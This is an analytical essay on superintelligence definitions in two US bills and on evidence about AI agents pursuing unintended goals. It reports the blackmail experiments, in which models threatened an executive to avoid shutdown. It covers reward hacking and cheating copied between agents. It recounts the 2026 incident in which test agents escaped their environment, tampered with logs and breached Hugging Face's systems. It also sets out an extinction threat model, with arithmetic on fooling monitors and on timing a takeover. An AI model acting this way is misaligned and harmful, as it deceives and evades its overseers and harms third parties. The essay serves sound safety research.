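Neither bill has made much progress. Legisletter's page on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, *S. 2938*, lists two cosponsors and no action after the referral. The Associated Press said the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse unless the present Congress passes them before it ends in early January 2027.

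Thresholds for training computation determine which developers must follow the rules for advanced AI, regardless of how autonomous their systems are. These thresholds become looser as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three every year. At that rate, in a little over two years developers could use only 10^25 operations to match a model that needs 10^26 today, far below the threshold in S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The bill allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a new definition of advanced AI, but the new definition would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

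### Three test cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to three systems. The first is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence. The second is a leading agent of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 running in a scaffold. The third is an imaginary system that gives better answers than the best human experts in every field but has no tools and does nothing between questions.

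| Definition | AlphaFold | Leading agent, December 2026 | Superhuman question-answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, Level 5 | No, because it is narrow | No | Yes, if it can also learn new skills |
| Soares and Yudkowsky's book | No | No | Probably, if describing the best plan counts as steering |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | No | Only if it also outperforms whole research fields |
| 2025 Statement | No | No | Yes, if it outperforms people by enough |
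| S. 2938 | No | Doubtful | Probably, because of how easily someone could modify it |
| Sanders-Casar, capability test | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar, disempowerment test | No | No evidence that it could | Only with people to carry out its plans |

AlphaFold is superhuman at its task but can't do anything else, and Genewein and colleagues cite it as a system that is not an ASI.

The leading agents are harder to classify because neither bill specifies which humans AI should be compared with. These agents can draft a contract, translate it into Finnish and write software to manage it, all of which are beyond most adults. They arguably already match an average adult across a broad range of cognitive tasks, which would make them illegal under the Sanders-Casar bill as summarized. They would fall short more often if compared with professionals in each field.

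Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) similarly objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strongest against what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include an AI's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, and modify its own functions. Some agents already deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that hacked another company during a test and tried to hide their cheating.

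How much this matters depends on how the bill treats such systems. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban them. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign the new department should watch for, which would be a much milder rule. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. The sponsors could answer much of the objection by specifying that a system has to outperform skilled professionals, and in how many fields.

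The autonomy condition is the main reason present agents fall outside S. 2938's definition of superintelligence. Agents can finish about a week's worth of well-defined work, but they are much less effective at pursuing broad objectives in open-ended environments. They could plausibly meet the bill's second condition if we compare them with average adults. The third is hedged with "potentially" and "plausibly", and agents that write code for AI research might meet it. The autonomy condition may not exclude agents for long, since OpenAI and Anthropic describe longer autonomous work as a goal.

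### "Can easily be modified"

S. 2938 might cover even the question-answerer, which stops after every answer and so seems to fail the autonomy condition completely. The bill also covers AI that can easily be modified to meet its conditions, and turning a chatbot into an agent is often easy. The bookkeeper's chatbot became an agent overnight, when she gave it a bank account, a goal and permission to continue.

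Someone could do the same to the question-answerer by writing a scaffold, which need only be a short program. A system that outperforms the best experts in every field should also be better than the best project manager at choosing the next step. The combination would probably work "effectively for long stretches", though it might fail if the system couldn't keep track of a long project or if small errors accumulated.

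The question-answerer meets the first condition even if, as the developer might fairly argue, this program doesn't modify the AI and only uses it as a component of a different product. The condition requires only that the AI "can enable a device or software" to operate autonomously, and the short program is software that the AI enables to operate autonomously.

Self-modification is a bigger obstacle. A person outside the company could connect the question-answerer to a web browser, but only the company could give it access to its own parameters and training code. Since the system would be better at AI research than any human researcher, it could presumably use that access to improve itself. S. 2938 doesn't specify who must be able to make the modification, so a court might decide that the company's ability is enough.

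The bill also doesn't define "easily." The word surely covers writing a program in an afternoon but not retraining a system for a year. The answer is less clear for a system whose developer has trained it to refuse any question about what to do next. Whether that system counts would depend on how much work it would take to undo the training, which may be hard to know before someone tries.

Karnofsky argued that a programmer can make a tool by leaving out the instruction to act. If so, another programmer can add that instruction. S. 2938 treats a system as autonomous if it lacks autonomy only because nobody has added it yet. This is sensible if the danger comes from whoever eventually adds autonomy, but less so if the developer can reliably prevent anyone from adding it, because a superintelligent tool might then be much safer than an agent and still meet the same definition.

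A broad reading would also have different consequences under the two bills. S. 2938 uses its definition to guide tests and advice to Congress, so a harmless tool that met it would cause little trouble. The Sanders-Casar bill would make it a crime to build such a tool. According to their summary, Sanders and Casar also include systems that can easily be modified, but only in the capability test. That test doesn't include autonomy, so the words have a different effect than in S. 2938 and would cover a system that needs only a little more training to be capable enough.

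### How far current systems are from the higher thresholds

The best evidence that AI is approaching the higher thresholds comes from problems that experts had failed to solve. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. An AI from OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can become infinite in a finite time. An AI-assisted project produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. AI also found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that would let an ordinary user gain more control over the computer.

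On these problems, AI succeeded where whole fields had not. But this is hard to compare with 200,000 person-years of work, because few mathematical problems have ever had more than a few hundred people working on them. Genewein and colleagues also require a superintelligence to outperform experts reliably, and reliability is hard to judge when successes attract more attention than failures. If a system solved 50 of the 1,000 open problems it attempted, each solution would be remarkable, but the system would have failed 95 per cent of the time.

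Leading models are often unreliable even on questions of fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. If it knew the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, it would answer about 24 of the others wrongly and admit that it didn't know the remaining 16. A user would get 84 answers, about 24 of them wrong, with no obvious way to tell which.

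Not all current systems have this limit. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the same firm reported a rate of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If Argon also knew 60 of the 100 answers, it would give about two wrong ones and decline the rest. Developers can evidently train a model to guess less. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows more, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

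Wrong guesses matter less in mathematics than elsewhere because a computer can check a proof and reject a bad one. A system that makes 100 attempts and gets one right can still solve a famous problem. A computer can't check a business plan or a peace negotiation this way, so people might discover a mistake only after acting on it. This helps explain how the same models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove and still fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

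METR's time horizons can be used to estimate roughly how far AI is from the threshold of 200,000 person-years. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At 50 working weeks a year, 200,000 person-years is 10 million weeks, which is a little more than 23 doublings from one week. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach the threshold in about seven years. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take almost 14.

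This calculation is not a forecast, because METR's scale uses tasks a single person can do, and nobody knows how to extend it to the work of a research field. It could be too pessimistic, since a company can run many thousands of agents at once and doesn't need any one of them to do the whole job. It could also be too optimistic, since adding agents helps only if they can divide the problem and recognise a good answer. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such bottlenecks will slow progress substantially or hardly at all.

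## 2024 to 2026: what AI agents did when they acted on their own

An AI agent can pursue a goal nobody intended without being able to outperform a whole research field. By 2026 researchers had detailed records of what agents did during hours or days of unsupervised work. In the most serious case, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

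Behaviour like this has at least three possible explanations. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent forges her signature to get an invoice paid. It may have a goal of its own that it acquired in training, such as getting every task marked as complete. It may be persisting too far in the goal she assigned, treating her rules as one more obstacle. Or it may be playing a role, because the firm's emails read like the start of a crime story and the model continued it. The signature is forged in every case, but the explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change:

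| Explanation | Someone assigns a different task | Someone offers an acceptable way to stop | Someone describes the same situation in duller words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal of its own | It still pursues its own goal where it can | It stops only if stopping serves that goal | Little changes |
| Excessive persistence | It drops the old goal and pursues the new one | It usually stops | Little changes |
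| Role-play | It plays whatever character the new text suggests | It does what the character would do | Its behaviour may change completely |

Real systems may mix these. If training rewards the same kind of persistence across thousands of tasks, the resulting habit may be hard to distinguish from a goal.

### Measuring goal-directedness

We first need a way to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it aims at that outcome helps us predict what it does.

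Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions. One assumes that the system chooses at random. The other assumes that it favours options that serve the goal but is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, the second prediction gives option a the probability:

p(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(b))

Here U(a) is how well option a serves the goal, the sum runs over all options b, and β is how strongly the system favours better options. The researchers find the β that best predicts the system's choices. The score is the average improvement over the random prediction, on a logarithmic scale.

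If one of four options achieves the goal, and a system picks it 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, the best β is about 1.95 and the score is 0.64 bits. A system that always picked the right option would score 2 bits, and one that chose at random would score zero. MacDermott and colleagues also give algorithms for a series of choices, where U must include the value of the options each choice leaves open.

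Someone still has to decide which outcomes can count as goals. Shah's twitching robot would get the maximum score if we allowed it the goal of making exactly those twitches. The measure also can't distinguish between the three explanations, because a model that reliably plays a greedy salesman is as predictable as one that is greedy.

A low score is ambiguous too, since the system may be trying and failing. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how fully a model uses its abilities. They gave models tasks that combine several skills, and used subtasks to test each skill separately. Suppose a model has to stack the tallest blocks it can find. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has some error. The subtasks show that it could build a 50-centimetre tower, while random stacking would give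 30 centimetres. If it measures each block only once and builds a 44-centimetre tower, it has achieved 70 per cent of the possible gain over random stacking.

Most of the models failed to apply their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. This supports Grace's suggestion that useful systems might be only weakly goal-directed. But the models date from early 2025 and could finish only much shorter tasks than today's models can, and developers have since trained agents to keep working.

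Researchers can also look for a goal inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model had to cross a two-dimensional grid to reach a target. The researchers decoded a rough map from the model's internal activity, showing its own position and the target's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. So the model had more than a habit of moving in certain directions. However, the researchers had assigned the target, and nobody has yet shown that the same methods can find an unassigned goal in an agent working on a real computer network.

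### The blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence of agents acting against people comes from staged tests. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model had instructions to promote American competitiveness. It then read that the company was changing direction, that an executive would shut the model down at five that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair.

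Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario. In a version adapted for them, o3 used blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the threat of shutdown and the conflict with the model's goal.

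The off-switch calculation, in which a system resists shutdown because it couldn't achieve its goal afterwards, seems to fit this behaviour but can't fully explain it in Claude Opus 4. In an earlier version of the test, Anthropic told the model that its replacement would share its values, and it still resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. A model that cared only about achieving its goals could have left the work to the replacement. Claude Opus 4 either placed some value on its own survival or was playing the role of a machine that does.

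The set-up encouraged role-play. Lynch and colleagues had deliberately left the model few other options, and they conceded that mentioning the affair next to the shutdown may have prompted it to use the affair to prevent the shutdown. They knew of no similar case in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised research of this kind, comparing it with claims in the 1970s that apes had learned sign language. Those claims relied too much on striking anecdotes and on attributing human motives to the animals.

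Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. This pattern could come from a model that has bad intentions but behaves well when it suspects a test, or from one that stops playing a character when it notices that the scenario is staged.

Later models did much better. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never behaved this way in the same tests. But it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. These findings weaken the test results as evidence of how it would behave in real situations.

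### Whether training teaches models to seek reward

A model may also seek a good grade, a more mundane goal than survival. Such a reward-seeker does whatever it believes its grader rewards, whether or not the user wants it. Turner had argued that trained systems needn't care about reward at all. It is hard to check whether a model does, because graders usually reward what users want. If a model learns that its grader favors a certain style of code and starts using it, the model may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that the user would like that style too.

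To distinguish reward-seeking from doing what users or developers want, Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained models on invented documents in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. They then observed which preferences the models followed. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The later versions followed the grader's preferences more often.

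This is the best evidence so far that training can give a model a goal nobody assigned. All the versions came from the same run, so the change probably came from the extra training. But the result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect didn't appear. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on how developers train a model.

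Whether a model learns task-specific tricks or a general habit of working out what the grader wants may depend partly on how varied its training tasks are. Suppose a training run reinforces 1,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one task, a trick that works only on that task can get as much reinforcement as the general habit. If they come from 100 tasks, each with its own trick, the run reinforces each trick only about 10 times but can still reinforce the general habit all 1,000 times.

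Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, puts such arguments into a mathematical framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested the framework on real training runs. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough. Developers have good commercial reasons to vary training, because customers want agents that can handle many kinds of work.

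Punishing bad behaviour may not remove the incentive. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns rewards for finishing tasks and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose finishing earns 1, and the agent finishes 10 per cent of tasks honestly or 60 per cent by cheating. The monitor catches 20 per cent of cheating attempts, at a cost of 2 each:

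Honest: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

Cheating: 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2

Training would therefore favour cheating, as it would whenever the monitor caught less than a quarter of the attempts. If the agent learned to evade the monitor, and the monitor caught only 5 per cent of attempts, cheating would be worth 0.5. More training could then make the agent less safe. Baum argues that an agent trained this way may treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. It might also learn to obey them only in situations that resemble safety training.

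The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). If Baum is right, we also need to know whether they behave equally well when monitors are unlikely to catch them.

A few models have gone further and considered their own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that an agent will try to keep its final goal. The goals GLM-5.3 was protecting seemed to match its developer's intentions, so its caution did no harm. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. Role-play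 might also explain this reasoning, because people have written a great deal about machines that protect their goals.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in groups, where one can copy another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Agents could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that passed anyway, which the instructions forbade. The whole project consisted of 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

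Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nobody to copy. Vaid found that the gap came largely from one sentence rather than from teamwork. Only the teams had been told that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 (44 per cent) cheated.

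Agents copied cheating they saw in other agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Vaid found that rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. A reward-seeker might copy an accepted cheat, because it shows what the grader rewards, but should have little reason to copy a rejected one. The finding therefore points to imitation, of other agents rather than of characters in fiction. If so, a few badly behaved agents could change the behaviour of a large group whose members would mostly have followed the rules on their own.

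### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident began with ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of text. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to find out how capable its models were. It started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of the agents involved in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI later said its Astra model was not involved, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

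| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents get onto the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy activity by agents brings the service down, and OpenAI rebuilds it, erasing their messages |
| 8 July | After OpenAI restarts its tests, agents create a new message board and get back onto the internet |
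| 10 July | An agent finds login credentials for Hugging Face that people had left exposed online |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems until the company locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 to 21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it discloses that they were responsible |

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents coordinated the others and assigned them work. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own software on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.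 By 19 July, the agents also had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs of trouble. After the breach, OpenAI locked away the research model and stopped using it, removed ExploitGym, and paused some of its training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. One of the independent investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning we get.

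People regained control, although OpenAI did not notice the attack in time. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. The attack was already fading by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The incident therefore shows that agents can get past ordinary security, but not that they could resist people trying to stop them.

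### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack similarly told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

There is strong evidence that persistence played a part. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. One agent noted that the attack was outside its assignment, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

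But the agents were trying to pass the test rather than do the task they had been given. Under their instructions, only the specified flaw counted, and an agent devoted to that task would have reported that it couldn't be done. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, within about four hours they had found a cheat that worked on every task. They then wrongly concluded from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Much of what they did next, including the break-in, was an attempt to find out how to fool that check. OpenAI wasn't using one, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

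Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
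| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model's interest in the scorer fits a reward-seeking goal acquired in training. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it.

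However, the agents also helped each other in ways a selfish reward-seeker would not have. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and passed on their notes when their runs were about to end. Some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, and one was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Many of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances, so they were giving up little. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together on some tasks, and thinks they generalised from this to cooperating without permission.

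Some of the messages read like fiction. Agents greeted the board excitedly and called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". One wrote that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent with a firm goal of its own shouldn't need another agent's permission, so this behavior fits role-play or a habit of following instructions better than it fits such a goal.

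A few agents refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. None alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. They also found very little reasoning about hiding from people. At least a fifth of the agents were interested in altering their own records, but those that gave a reason wanted to fool the scorer.

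The two reports differ on how far this tampering went. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in about 7 per cent of the records they received, all in small and obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler tampering. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

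I think the agents' persistence in trying to pass the test best explains this evidence, and that training made both the cheating and the cooperation more likely.

OpenAI's later tests are consistent with this. When OpenAI gave the models the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. If a model were pursuing a fixed goal of its own, changing its surroundings should have less effect, unless the model has learned, as Baum fears, to follow the rules only where it expects people to enforce them.

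### What each explanation implies for extinction

If the agents had a goal of their own, the incident supports the claim in Bostrom's argument that critics doubt most, which is that a machine will pursue a final goal people didn't choose. But a passing grade is a very limited goal, and most of the agents' plans ended with their test. The extinction argument requires a goal that extends much further into the future. A reward-seeker might develop one if it came to care about securing its rewards permanently, but the records don't show any agent planning for that.

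Excessive persistence requires less, because the agent's goal can come from a person. Russell's coffee robot also gets its goal this way, and it becomes dangerous because it removes whatever stands in its way. The Hugging Face agents behaved much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since two-thirds of those in the sample sought credentials or infrastructure for general use. Even the volunteers fit Bostrom's theory, in which an agent may give up its own existence if others can carry on its work. This danger grows with an agent's abilities, but it has a more obvious remedy. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible, which should prevent most such behaviour if persistence was the main cause.

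Role-play makes a long campaign against humanity less likely, because a character may disappear when the surrounding text changes. A single episode is still just as harmful, since Hugging Face's servers were compromised regardless of what the agents were imitating. Groups of agents could also keep one another in character. New agents on the message board found messages from agents that were already cheating, and during the main attack most of the new agents quickly joined in.

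Researchers could test these explanations by recreating the incident and changing one condition at a time. They could tell some agents that reporting an impossible task earns full marks, replace the excited messages with dry ones, or use the method of Højmark and colleagues to make the grader and the user disagree. If agents stopped when they could report the task as impossible and still earn full marks, that would favour the persistence explanation. If they carried on only when the messages were excited, that would favour the role-play explanation. If they followed the grader against the user in every version, they would probably have a goal of their own. The independent investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse. The investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that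 its own researchers couldn't use it either.

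## 2025 to 2026: how digital action could lead to human extinction

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 affected only computers. An AI that killed everyone would also have to act in the physical world, and afterward it would have to maintain its own supply of electricity and chips. Writers who expect extinction think a superintelligence could do both. Critics reply that intelligence alone doesn't give a machine the means to do so, and that people can withhold those means.

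### From a wrong goal to extinction

Soares and Yudkowsky's book, MIRI's *The Problem* and the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues contain versions of the same argument. It can be set out in seven steps:

1. Developers build a superintelligence that pursues long-term goals.
2. Training gives it goals that the developers didn't intend.
3. It expects people to interfere, so it behaves well while they can still stop it.
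4. It gains influence over the physical world through people, money, infrastructure or machines.
5. It stops needing human labour.
6. It kills people to remove a threat or to use their resources, or it makes the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of something else.
7. Nobody survives, even in remote places.

MIRI defends the first step by arguing that solving long, complicated problems is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and finds a new plan whenever its opponent blocks the old one. MIRI thinks long real-world projects require the same persistence. It noted that ChatGPT didn't seem to have strong goals and was bad at long projects, and it expected both to change together. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, and the Hugging Face agents were persistent.

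But Stockfish stops when the game ends. The extinction argument depends on an AI having a goal that outlasts its task, and MIRI's point about long projects doesn't establish that an AI would have one.

For the second step, MIRI compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which stopped being a good guide to nutrition when people invented junk food. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar failure in a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end.

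The third step makes the second hard to correct. Like Bostrom, MIRI thinks good behaviour from a weak system is little evidence of how it would behave with more power. It compares testing a weak system to giving someone power in a board game while they know we are watching.

Readers disputed this in the comments when MIRI reposted the essay on *LessWrong*. One objected that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too, so a change of circumstances isn't enough to make failure likely. A defender replied with an example in which 24 things change between the safe tests and the dangerous situation. Careful researchers observe early signs of 12 and anticipate another 6, which leaves 6 that nobody has prepared for. Whether failure is likely depends on how dangerous those 6 are. If each has a 10 per cent chance of defeating the safety measures, independently of the others, there is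 a 47 per cent chance that at least one will, compared with 6 per cent if each has a 1 per cent chance.

The authors agree on most of the steps but draw different conclusions:

| | MIRI | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Could a superintelligence lack goals? | Probably not | Yes, and developers should aim for this |
| Main reason for conflict | It wants resources and no rivals | It wants to avoid being switched off |
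| How likely is extinction? | The default outcome if governments don't intervene | Unknown, but too severe to risk |
| Remedy | Stop building superintelligence, probably for a long time | Build systems without goals, and don't build superintelligent agents until they are safe by design |

Soares and Yudkowsky, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agree with MIRI that extinction is the default outcome. MIRI argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be bad for people. It compares expecting a good outcome to thinking a lottery ticket has even odds because it will either win or lose. Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorem applies here too, because training doesn't pick goals at random from all the possible ones. Bengio and colleagues don't need MIRI's claim about goals, because they rely on the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid taking a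 very severe risk until they have evaluated it carefully.

### Getting from a computer to the physical world

An AI without a body can act through people. Bengio and colleagues point out that it wouldn't have to persuade everyone, because in a government or company with a strict hierarchy it could influence the leader, who directs the rest. They compare superhuman persuasion to an adult talking a child into something bad for the child. They concede that every attempt is risky, since a person who isn't persuaded now knows part of the plan.

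Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. They object that participants in tests of AI persuasion have very little to lose by being persuaded. In one study, agreeing with the AI cost some participants nothing and others a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

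This is a good reason not to conclude from such tests that an AI could talk an officer into treason. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could hire people. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI could pay people or companies for individual tasks with money it had stolen online. Someone who accepts a well-paid job is acting in her own interests as far as she can tell, and an electrician who wires a data centre needn't know which AI will run there.

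An AI could also act through connected infrastructure. If it took over a grid operator's computers, it could switch off power lines, but it couldn't replace a fallen pylon. This kind of access is more useful for causing damage than for building things, and steps 5 and 6 require a great deal of building.

MIRI expects a superintelligence to win mainly by inventing better technology, for which it would need laboratories. MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, so they do about 200 years of thinking each week. MIRI accepts that inventions wouldn't arrive 10,000 times as fast, because experiments take time.

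Suppose a project needs 50 weeks of thinking and 50 weeks of experiments. Thinking 10,000 times as fast would only about halve the total time. To finish 20 times as fast, the scientists would also have to cut the experiments to about 5 weeks. MIRI thinks they could do much of this through planning and simulation, as designers of space probes do because they can't run many tests. Their success would depend on how well existing knowledge predicts experimental results, which is hard to judge for technology that doesn't exist yet.

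Robots would give an AI the most direct control. At the end of 2026, robots weld cars, carry goods around warehouses and drive taxis in some cities. Automated laboratories can prepare and measure samples day and night on instructions sent over the internet. But most of these machines do a narrow range of work in places that suit them, and people install, restock and repair them. An AI could use them for particular jobs, but they are far from able to maintain a power grid or a chip factory without people.

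### Living without human labour

This makes the fifth step the hardest. Bengio and colleagues accept that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, a rogue AI would depend on human industry for energy and hardware. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose electricity, and even if some power stations kept running, nobody would replace its worn-out chips.

A capable AI would presumably foresee this and keep people alive for as long as it needed them. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it can keep running indefinitely. If it kills everyone now, it has a 10 per cent chance of keeping its supplies going, so this plan is worth 10 units. If it waits ten years for machines that can replace people, people have a 5 per cent chance each year of catching it and shutting it down. It then has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting the ten years, so waiting is worth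 about 60 units. Killing everyone now is the better plan only if the chance of getting caught is above about 20 per cent a year.

Waiting also gives people time to stop the AI, which they do 40 per cent of the time in this example. Bengio and colleagues add that an AI that knew a new version was about to replace it might act early, even if it wasn't sure its plan would work. An early attempt could do terrible damage but would be less likely to kill everyone.

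People are also trying to make machines that need less human labour, for ordinary commercial reasons. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI could use its political influence to speed this up by encouraging investment in robotics and data centres. In Soares and Yudkowsky's book, a fictional AI called Sable keeps most people alive and working until robots can take over. An AI's need for labour wouldn't necessarily protect everyone either. It would need the people who kept its supply chain going and those who fed and housed them, but this might be far fewer than eight billion people.

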